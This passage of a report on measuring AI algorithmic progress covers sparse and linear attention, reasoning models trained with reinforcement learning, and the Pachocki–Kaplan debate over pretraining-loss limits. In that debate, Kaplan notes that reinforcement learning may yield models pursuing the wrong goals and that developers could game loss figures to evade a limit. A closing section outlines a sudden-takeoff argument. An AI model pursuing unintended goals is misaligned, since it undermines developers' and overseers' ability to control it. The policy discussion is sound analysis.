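Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, used different chips and found a similar share, two-thirds, at 128,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's report shows the fall in running costs only in a chart of estimates based on its own service. The business news site Verdict reported that DeepSeek roughly halved its prices, but this is only indirect evidence of lower costs. The savings are mostly on long texts. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, where selecting 2,048 tokens leaves out at most half, so a measure based on pretraining compute would have shown almost no gain.

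DeepSeek's later models reduced the computation needed for selection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries, so that the indexer has fewer to score. On a text of a million tokens, it needs 27% of its predecessor's operations per token and 10% of the memory. In the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the first indexer in the second half of the network scans the whole text and draws up a list of, for example, 16,384 candidates, and the later indexers there search only that list. The first scan still takes more computation as the text grows, so a quadratic term remains, but it has little practical effect at a million tokens. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation per generated token by only a quarter, by a measure in which DeepSeek gives less weight to low-precision operations.

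### How far the method had spread

By late 2026, sparse attention of this kind was common in Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5 family uses DeepSeek's version, and the delivery company Meituan uses a modified version in its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0. Outsiders can't tell whether the closed US models use anything similar.

Subquadratic, a small Miami company, has claimed to make the selection step linear as well. Verdict calls that claim unverified. The company has conceded that it did not train its model from scratch, and a former OpenAI researcher thought the model was almost certainly an adapted open model. But an outside evaluation supported some of the company's results, including near-perfect retrieval from texts of 12 million tokens.

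### What outsiders could measure

Outsiders could calculate DeepSeek-V3's gain in training compute efficiency on the day it was released. They needed only the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and published figures for a comparable model, which Meta had already provided. The result was easy to interpret because the two models share a base design, so the same rule for counting operations applies to both once the experts that a token doesn't use are excluded.

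Outsiders could also adapt the methods. By February 2025, other researchers had published *Towards Economical Inference*, which describes a way to put DeepSeek's latent attention into any transformer-based language model. Meta's next generation, Llama 4, also used mixture of experts, as *LIMINAL* (2025) notes. Dilbaz and colleagues at the US company Writer later improved sparse attention using only the released weights. They let each layer use an earlier layer's selection while the indexer prepared the next selection. Combined with an existing technique that skips some of the indexers, this made DeepSeek-V3.2 generate text 1.32 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, with no retraining and little loss of accuracy.

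Without DeepSeek's training text, though, outsiders could not repeat the run or separate the effect of better data from that of better methods. The exercise would have failed at the first step for a closed model, whose developer does not publish parameter and token counts.

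## Reasoning models: gains that pretraining loss does not show

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Neither model seems to have needed a new architecture. R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, and o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which suggests that OpenAI also started from a transformer it already had. The improvement came from a second stage of training and from longer answers, so someone who followed only the pretraining loss would have missed it.

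### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers make reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks each one right or wrong, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

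DeepSeek's method for training R1 has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, and 4 of 16 attempts reach the right answer, 1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again with a different approach.

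If all 16 attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The sample efficiency black hole* that the model therefore needs some chance of finding the solution from the start. A model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten will get at least one right answer in 81% of groups of 16, while a model that succeeds one time in a thousand will do so in only 1.6% of groups. The method works far better on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable, and a test on a small model could easily make it look useless.

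DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 using reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek later reported in the journal *Nature* that all the extra training for R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what DeepSeek-V3 had taken. V3 and R1 have the same architecture and pretraining compute, so comparing them on either would not have revealed the gain.

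### More compute for each answer

Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a 200-token answer takes about 1.5 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 50 times larger. The extra tokens act as working notes, because attention lets the model draw on every step it has written.

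OpenAI published two charts with o1, one plotting its AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for each answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic. OpenAI removed the numbers from them, so outsiders could not tell how much compute it had used, but they could still measure the slopes. Increasing the compute per answer 100-fold raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so if it stayed straight, the same improvement would have taken 10,000 times as much training compute.

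The same trained model could thus score 20% or 80% on the same exam, depending on how much compute it used to answer. A reasoning model's benchmark score means little unless that amount is reported, and training compute figures do not include it.

### Signs before o1

The basic idea was public more than two years before o1. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more problems if they write out the steps. Eight worked examples in the prompt, with no further training, raised the score of Google's PaLM on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%.

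In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki writes that GPT-4's skill at this kind of reasoning motivated the company to develop the ability deliberately. OpenAI's inside knowledge of its own model therefore gave it a reason to expect the gain. OpenAI also published some of its work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to a problem while a second model picked the best, and accuracy rose with the number of solutions. Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning in November 2023, and on its successor, code-named Strawberry, in July 2024.

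A month before o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured part of the effect. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra compute at answer time could improve results more than making the model 14 times larger. An attentive outsider could have expected models that reason for longer, but could not have known how well reinforcement learning would work on a leading model.

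In late 2024 the press reported that scaling was "hitting a wall". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that December in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Clark accepted that larger models were bringing smaller improvements on hard benchmarks, but thought the methods behind o3, o1's successor, had if anything sped up progress. Observers now also had to count the compute a model used after training. The reports of a wall were a fair description of pretraining, but they appeared in the same months as some of the largest gains in capability.

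### How much pretraining would it have replaced?

Epoch AI has estimated that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Public scores allow a rough check of this estimate, because OpenAI also tried the tenfold increase. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and then quietly retired the model.

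On the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI publishes it, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and the original GPT-4 125.8, a difference of 11.4 points. The finished o1 scores 13.3 points more than the GPT-4o of August 2024, and o3 scores 17.8 points more. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed in their work on efficiency, then:

o1's gain = 10^(13.3 / 11.4) ≈ 15 times the pretraining compute

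o3's gain = 10^(17.8 / 11.4) ≈ 36 times the pretraining compute

The check is crude. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 and must have benefited from other improvements, so ten times the compute alone would have added fewer than 11.4 points, and the true compute equivalents of the reasoning models' gains would be higher. On the other hand, o3 benefited from several more months of general progress, and both reasoning models used much more compute per answer. The scores are also imprecise, with Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 running from 114.6 to 132.7. A factor of ten looks about right for the first reasoning models and possibly too low for o3.

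The same check fails for R1. Its score is 139.3, only 2.8 points more than DeepSeek-V3's, but the V3 in the table is an update from March 2025, two months after R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained even the original V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 model. When a developer distills a reasoning model into its ordinary models, they get some of the gain, and the difference in scores then understates what reasoning added.

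The factor of ten also doesn't apply to every kind of work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on METR's time horizon (how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time) and on an index of mathematics tests. All three draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The exception was the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, perhaps partly because it tightly limits attempts and tools. But it also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

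### When did progress speed up?

Epoch AI dates the near doubling in its index's growth to April 2024, five months before the o1 preview. It finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon in October. April seems too early for reasoning models to be the cause, but the record scores around that time partly explain the early date.

| Model | Release | Score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
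| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | No |
| o1 preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 | Yes |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | Yes |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the record by several points without the new kind of reinforcement learning, although much of this rise could be measurement error, since its score has a wide interval (125.2 to 134.0). The fitting method may also have made the April date too early, because two joined straight lines can't follow a sudden jump in scores, and the best fit often has them meet some months before it. The date is therefore weak evidence that something other than reasoning started the acceleration.

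Epoch AI's later study avoided this problem by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores and testing how well each predicted the next six months. The best overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Because of the steeper slope, the error in an old forecast grows every month, whereas a single jump would have made it wrong by a fixed amount. Several other curves predicted almost as well, however, so the study does not establish a precise rate. It also does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer answers that arrived with it.

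The April 2024 date is based on scores that run to December 2025, so this confirmation came at least a year after o1. Outsiders needed it to judge how much faster the whole field was moving, although they already knew that something had changed because OpenAI had announced o1 as a new kind of model.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L). GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to 37%, and GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, or 47%.

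From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the public capability score rose by 7 points. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.01, but the score rose by 21 points. Mowshowitz notes that the loss had still changed little by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. The loss later began to fall faster, at 0.156 a year instead of 0.022, a change Cotra and Denain date to February 2026. This acceleration is clear in the loss curve, unlike the one in 2024, which barely shows. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research.

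Part of the flat stretch may not be real. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more text on average, a loss of 0.90 per token would become 0.945 for a model that predicted the text equally well, which could have hidden real progress in pretraining. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting bits per byte, which would remove this problem because the size of a byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

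Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. The argument for using loss is that benchmarks become obsolete. The tests used for GPT-2 were largely useless by GPT-4, while loss has kept falling with each generation and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

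The article concedes that the measure has weaknesses besides the difficulty of comparing companies. Pretraining loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering that loss. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either.

The floor matters a great deal for anyone setting a limit, because the same loss reading could mark a huge advance or a fairly ordinary one. Suppose the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.60, the part that developers can still reduce halves, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.30, that part falls by only 17%, from 0.46 to 0.38. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the fall would take about 1,000 times as much compute in the first case and about 7 times as much in the second, unless methods also improved.

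### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December 2026. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The main gain that pretraining loss does not show comes from reinforcement learning, which raises capability at a constant loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and Epoch AI's public scores are added here for comparison.

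| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 drop in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would have raised the score by less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

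Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan describing loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound. This means that a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, though a model with a high loss may also be capable.

The two columns of scores agree closely, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. But the confirmation is only partly independent. According to the notes on *Epoch AI* by hugobowne, Anthropic's version takes most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public data and adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to the same notes, scores on the two scales shouldn't be compared directly, because few results link the internal and external data.

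Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the figure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. If the test set were made of code, for instance, the developer might move much of its code from pretraining to a later stage. A developer can also train a model to do badly on benchmarks, but doing so without weakening the model elsewhere is probably harder.

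The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another point from Anthropic's post, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. A cap on loss restricts how good a pretrained model may be, but it doesn't stop developers from learning to reach that level with less compute. Efficiency gains could accumulate while the limit was in place, and the loss curve would stay flat until the limit was lifted.

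### What each measure can detect

Kaplan's first objection is correct for a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". The two disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan supports publishing loss figures, but also wants to track capability once all training is complete, with a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kaplan would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a similar measure.

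Any model that assigns probabilities to text has a loss, whatever its architecture, an advantage that got little attention in the exchange. If a company replaced the transformer with something much better at prediction, the loss would fall before anyone had trained the model to reason or tested it on any benchmark. Better pretraining data would also lower the loss if it helped with the kind of text in the test set. But outsiders can calculate a closed model's loss only if its developer cooperates, and OpenAI published its curve nine months after the break in February.

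A capability index can detect gains from any stage of training, including reinforcement learning, without the developer's help. But its results depend on which benchmarks it includes and how much compute the model may use for each answer. It would also miss an ability that no benchmark measures, the kind that most concerns Pachocki.

Neither figure measures efficiency unless the training compute is also known, including the compute used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI left the numbers for reinforcement learning compute off its o1 chart.

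OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan in the first days after the post, though Pachocki had already conceded the central point about reasoning. Each company's figures still come from its own measurements of its own models. Faisal reports that Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to check the numbers for models that nobody else can use.

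## Hybrid and non-transformer models

DeepSeek's methods and reinforcement learning made transformers more efficient without replacing them. Since 2025, however, several developers have replaced most of the full attention layers in their large models with more efficient ones, which save a lot of memory and computation on long texts but much less in pretraining. In the same period, a few small companies have announced designs that they say go beyond the transformer. Their results come mostly from narrow tests, so it is hard to tell whether they have found a general gain.

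### Memory that does not grow with the text

A transformer stores the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A linear attention layer keeps one square grid of numbers, or matrix, and adds each new token to it. Suppose each token's key k, value v and query q is a list of 128 numbers. To store a token, the layer multiplies every number in v by every number in k and adds the 16,384 products to the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the current token's query then gives

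output = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + (k₃ · q) v₃ + …

This is a weighted sum of the earlier values, as in full attention. But full attention first turns the matches k · q into positive weights that add up to 1, which requires keeping every key. Linear attention simplifies this step, so it can add each token to a running total and then discard it. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that such a layer is mathematically a recurrent network, like the LSTM. Unlike an LSTM's, its updates are simple enough for a chip to process a whole training text at once.

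Mamba, the best-known state-space model, also keeps a state of fixed size and uses each token to set how much to retain and how much to add. According to Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, earlier linear attention and state-space models had similar equations, and Mamba's selective updating came from the gates of the LSTM and related models.

How much memory linear attention saves depends on what it is compared with. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, each linear attention operation keeps one matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The table uses that figure for a layer with 128 such operations, matching the number of attention operations in a DeepSeek-V3 layer.

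| Numbers stored in one layer | 1,000-token text | 100,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 33 million | 3.3 billion |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 0.6 million | 58 million |
| Linear attention | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |

At two bytes per number, the 100,000-token text takes up 6.6 gigabytes per layer with full attention and 4 megabytes with linear attention, about 1,560 times less. But DeepSeek's compression had already reduced the 6.6 gigabytes to 115 megabytes, so a developer who uses it would cut memory by a factor of only 27 by switching to linear attention. For texts shorter than about 3,600 tokens, the compressed store is smaller than the one linear attention needs.

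A model with a fixed-size memory cannot always recall earlier text exactly. A 128 × 128 matrix can store at most 128 unrelated key-value pairs without interference between them. A model has many such matrices, but a text of 100,000 tokens can still contain more pairs than they can store separately.

Newer designs use the space better. Before storing a token, Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention checks what the matrix already returns for that token's key and writes only the difference. It also lets old information fade at a separate rate for each row of the matrix. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3-Next, applies a single rate to the whole matrix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared the two methods in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.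 Chinchilla's predicted loss was lower than Gopher's by a similar amount, 0.026, though on different text.

### Hybrids in large models

Most developers build hybrids rather than rely on a fixed memory alone. A hybrid places a small fraction of full attention layers among layers that need less compute, and the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes this practice as widely adopted. The full attention layers can still retrieve any detail exactly. The other layers need only a state of constant size while the model generates text, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) notes for Mamba-2.

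IBM built its Granite 4.0 models mainly from Mamba-2 layers. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's AI models, told IBM's own magazine that the company had seen memory reductions of up to 70%, enough for one chip to run what used to take several. IBM also says a 3-billion-parameter hybrid outperforms its earlier 8-billion-parameter transformer. But the hybrid also belongs to a later generation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hybrid design.

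*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison, between a hybrid and a model with full (latent) attention trained using the same recipe. The hybrid won on every task evaluated. *Kimi Linear* also reports that the hybrid cuts the memory used to store earlier text by up to 75% and generates up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens. The 75% follows from the design, because three in every four layers store fixed-size matrices instead of keys and values, and on a long text these matrices take up almost no memory by comparison. Moonshot ran these tests itself, but it released the weights and code so that others could check the results.

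The approach has since reached much larger models. Nvidia's hybrids grew from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with 31.6 billion parameters, to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion. In October 2026 the company published *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which describes more Mamba hybrids. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to i-SCOOP, K3 scored 57 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, level with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The next-best open-weight model scored 51.1.

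| Model | Released | Parameters (used per token) | Cheaper layers | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion (3 billion) | Linear attention | 7 of 27 layers |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion (3.2 billion) | Mamba-2 | A few layers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion) | Mamba-2 | A few layers |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Linear attention | 24 of 93 layers |

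All of this was public, and SemiAnalysis could list which of K3's layers use full attention because the released configuration file numbers them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), first published two days before Moonshot announced K3, predicted that the largest models would keep full attention in a minority of their layers. K3's share of 25.8% was slightly above the predicted range but close to the usual 2026 share of about a quarter. The prediction was fairly safe, since Moonshot had used almost the same proportion nine months earlier.

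Public knowledge of why hybrids work lagged behind their use. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (October 2025), Bae, Acun and colleagues wrote that nobody had clearly shared a systematic comparison of ways to combine the layers. Outsiders could see that hybrids were spreading, but would have had trouble estimating how much each design choice helped.

### Why MiniMax went back

On 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot submitted the Kimi Linear paper, another Chinese developer explained why it had moved in the opposite direction. MiniMax (2025) had used linear attention before, but built its new M2 model with full attention throughout, because in a production system the cheaper methods still had "some way to go". Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, had received so many questions about the decision that the company published an answer, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

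MiniMax's team reported that linear attention worked well on ordinary prompts but lost accuracy in reasoning and in conversations with many turns. These uses matter most for agents, and a standard set of short questions would not have revealed the problem. The team also tried a hybrid in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens. Raschka recounts in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that they rejected this too, and that all 62 of M2's layers use full attention.

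Full attention has also become more efficient, which makes it harder to replace. In each M2 layer, 48 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values, so the model stores a sixth of the keys and values it would need if each set of queries had its own. Alternatives therefore offer a much smaller improvement over this version than over the attention of 2017.

LMSYS (2025) called MiniMax's return a pragmatic choice rather than a rejection of efficient attention, and thought a new method's success also depended on good evaluations, data and software. Later developments have supported this view. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use a new sparse attention mechanism, and Moonshot's much larger K3 shows that linear attention can support a strong model if the developer solves the practical problems.

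### Little saved in pretraining

The compute that full attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, but developers do most pretraining on fairly short texts. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, of which about 3.3 × 10^24 went to operations other than comparing tokens. If comparing tokens had taken no compute, DeepSeek would have used 11% less in total, an efficiency gain of about 1.1×. Replacing three in four attention layers would have saved at most 8%.

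One can make a similar estimate for any dense transformer. Let d be the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. Each layer has about 12d² parameters and uses each of them in one multiplication per token. In a text of T tokens, a token has about T/2 earlier tokens on average. Attention needs d multiplications to score each of them and another d to add its value, or T × d in total. So

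cost of comparing tokens / cost of everything else = (T × d) / (12d²) = T / (12d)

For texts of 8,192 tokens, the ratio is 67% in a model of width 1,024, 17% at a width of 4,096 and 4% at 16,384. Reducing the compute used for attention therefore saves a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, unless the texts get longer too.

Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Linear attention can account for only part of that gain, because the company also credits a sparser mixture of experts, better data, a better training recipe and a new way for layers to draw on earlier layers. Kimi Linear's better scores suggest that a linear layer could still improve pretraining by learning more from each operation.

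Reducing the compute needed to run a model can also reduce the compute needed to train it. During reinforcement learning, a model writes long attempts at every problem, and linear attention helps most with generating them. According to codepointer, Moonshot used the compute it saved through more efficient attention and faster software to run reinforcement learning in 51 million simulated computers. A monitor who looked only at pretraining compute would have underestimated the value of linear attention.

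### A modern LSTM

The xLSTM has no full attention layers. Beck and colleagues trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs on between 2 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and found that the xLSTM's advantage over the transformer held across nearly five orders of magnitude of compute.

The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from its larger size. Among models of the best size for their compute budget, loss depended on size in almost the same way in both designs, but the best xLSTM for a given budget was larger. Beck and colleagues think that saving compute on attention allows the xLSTM to have more parameters. When they repeated the comparison with texts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, the best size for a transformer shrank as the texts grew longer, while the best size for an xLSTM stayed about the same.

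If that explanation is right, the gain should shrink as models get wider. The main experiments used texts of 8,192 tokens and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Attention takes a substantial share of the compute in those models, but it would take only a few percent in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A small test would therefore overstate the xLSTM's advantage in pretraining, whereas small tests of the original transformer understated its lead over the LSTM.

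The comparison also favors the xLSTM because the transformers it was tested against followed the design of Llama 2, a dense model from 2023, without mixture of experts or compressed keys and values. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM, although they published their code and data. Their largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/450 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The study is good evidence that a recurrent network can compete with a transformer, which few people would have expected of the original LSTM, but not that it would outperform transformers at the frontier.

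### Tiny models on puzzles

Some challengers are far smaller. HRM and TRM, two recursive models that drew attention in 2025, keep a draft answer and a hidden working state, and improve the draft by running the same small network over both many times. They did well on sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

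*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that HRM and TRM learn from the example pairs of the puzzles on which they will be tested, so they cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training. Both models have very few parameters but are still expensive to use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, put the cost at $1.48 a puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM, while OpenAI's small language model GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, cost 4 cents.

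BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway presented in August 2026, avoids the extra training. It updates a fixed-size memory with each example pair and leaves its parameters unchanged. It then encodes the new grid in a separate workspace and processes it repeatedly before answering, without writing out any reasoning. With 150 million parameters, it solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (29.5%) in at most two attempts each.

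Pathway puts the cost at $0.0007 a puzzle, based on 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip at $3 an hour. Luna solved slightly more of the puzzles, 34.2%. The size of the saving depends on which figures one compares.

| Luna's price per puzzle | BDH-CQ's cost per puzzle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $0.040, before OpenAI's price cut in July | $0.0007 | 57 |
| $0.008, after the cut | $0.0007 | 11 |
| $0.008, after the cut | $0.00265 | 3 |

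The cost in the last row comes from a later part of the same paper, where the standard setting also solves 118 of the 400 puzzles. Even the cheapest setting there costs $0.00088 and solves only 111. The ratio fell from 57 to 11 because OpenAI changed a price, not because either model's efficiency changed. The comparison also sets Pathway's hardware cost alone against OpenAI's selling price, which has to cover other costs and any profit.

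The score is probably sound, but the checks on it were less independent than they seem. Auditors from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced it without access to the weights, but they are also co-authors of the paper. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes one of them, Richard Zhong, as an independent verifier. It also quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, who says he replicated the result.

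It is much less clear whether the comparison reflects efficiency in general, because Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, while Luna is a general language model that can also write programs and translate letters. A specialized tool can be far more efficient than a general model at its own task, as a pocket calculator is at long division. Isolating the effect of the architecture would require training a transformer with 150 million parameters on the same puzzles. Outsiders cannot do that, because some of the training puzzles are private and Pathway keeps the training recipe and the exact update rules secret.

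The model's skills are uneven even within its speciality. After seeing examples of two to four bars sorted by height, it sorted six bars correctly in 29 of 36 cases but eight bars in only 1 of 24. It moved a pattern to a marked spot correctly every time, but always failed when it also had to swap two of the pattern's colours. Engdahl and colleagues also report a score of 59% on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles that was part of the training data.

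The paper says that early experiments found transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but gives no data for this. According to Live Science, Pathway still only plans to scale the design up to 600 billion parameters and build a full language model with it. Outsiders would learn much more from loss curves for a few small language models built on the design, compared with transformers trained on the same text, than from another puzzle score.

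### A 12-million-token model of uncertain origin

Opinion is divided on Subquadratic, the Miami company that claims to have made the selection step of sparse attention linear. One engineer quoted by Verdict said its model was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "the Theranos of AI", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

The outside evaluation came from the data firm Appen, which also found coding scores close to those of leading models. Near-perfect retrieval shows that a model can find a passage, but not how much computation the search took. Timing the selection step would be more informative. Going from 6 to 12 million tokens should roughly double the time if the step is linear and quadruple it if the step is quadratic, and the difference would be easy to detect at these lengths.

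Subquadratic's admission that it didn't train the model from scratch matters more for measuring efficiency. The model's coding ability may come largely from the open model the company started with, possibly one of DeepSeek's, and any fair comparison should include the compute used to pretrain that open model. At best, Subquadratic has found a way to run long texts through an existing transformer with less compute. That would be valuable, but it would not reduce the compute needed to pretrain a new model.

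### Could a brain-like method arrive without warning?

The models covered so far in this section still learn by the usual methods of deep learning, on ordinary AI chips. Steven Byrnes, who also wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects a much larger break. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is roughly as follows.

1. The human cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets.
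2. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.
3. That method needs little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4.
4. Such a system would not get its abilities by imitating human text, so it would look unimpressive until it could work things out for itself. Any obstacle to superintelligence would also have stopped it from reaching that point.
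5. The step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would therefore take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years.

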